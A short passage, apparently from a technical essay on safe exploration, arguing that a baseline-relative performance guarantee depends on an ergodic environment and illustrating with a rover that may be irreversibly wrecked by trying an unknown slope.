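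More importantly, the proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, so every mistake is temporary. Suppose that the baseline is to drive on the road for 1 point a day, that a wrecked rover earns nothing from then on, and that $\alpha$ is 10%. After 1,000 days on the road, the rover has 1,000 points and needs only 900. It could earn nothing for the next 111 days and still satisfy the condition, so the condition allows it to try an unknown slope for a hundred days. In an ergodic environment, the rover could return to the road after a disappointing trial and rebuild its reserve. But if the slope is loose and wrecks the rover, its total falls below the required level on day 1,112, and the shortfall then grows by 0.9 points a day.
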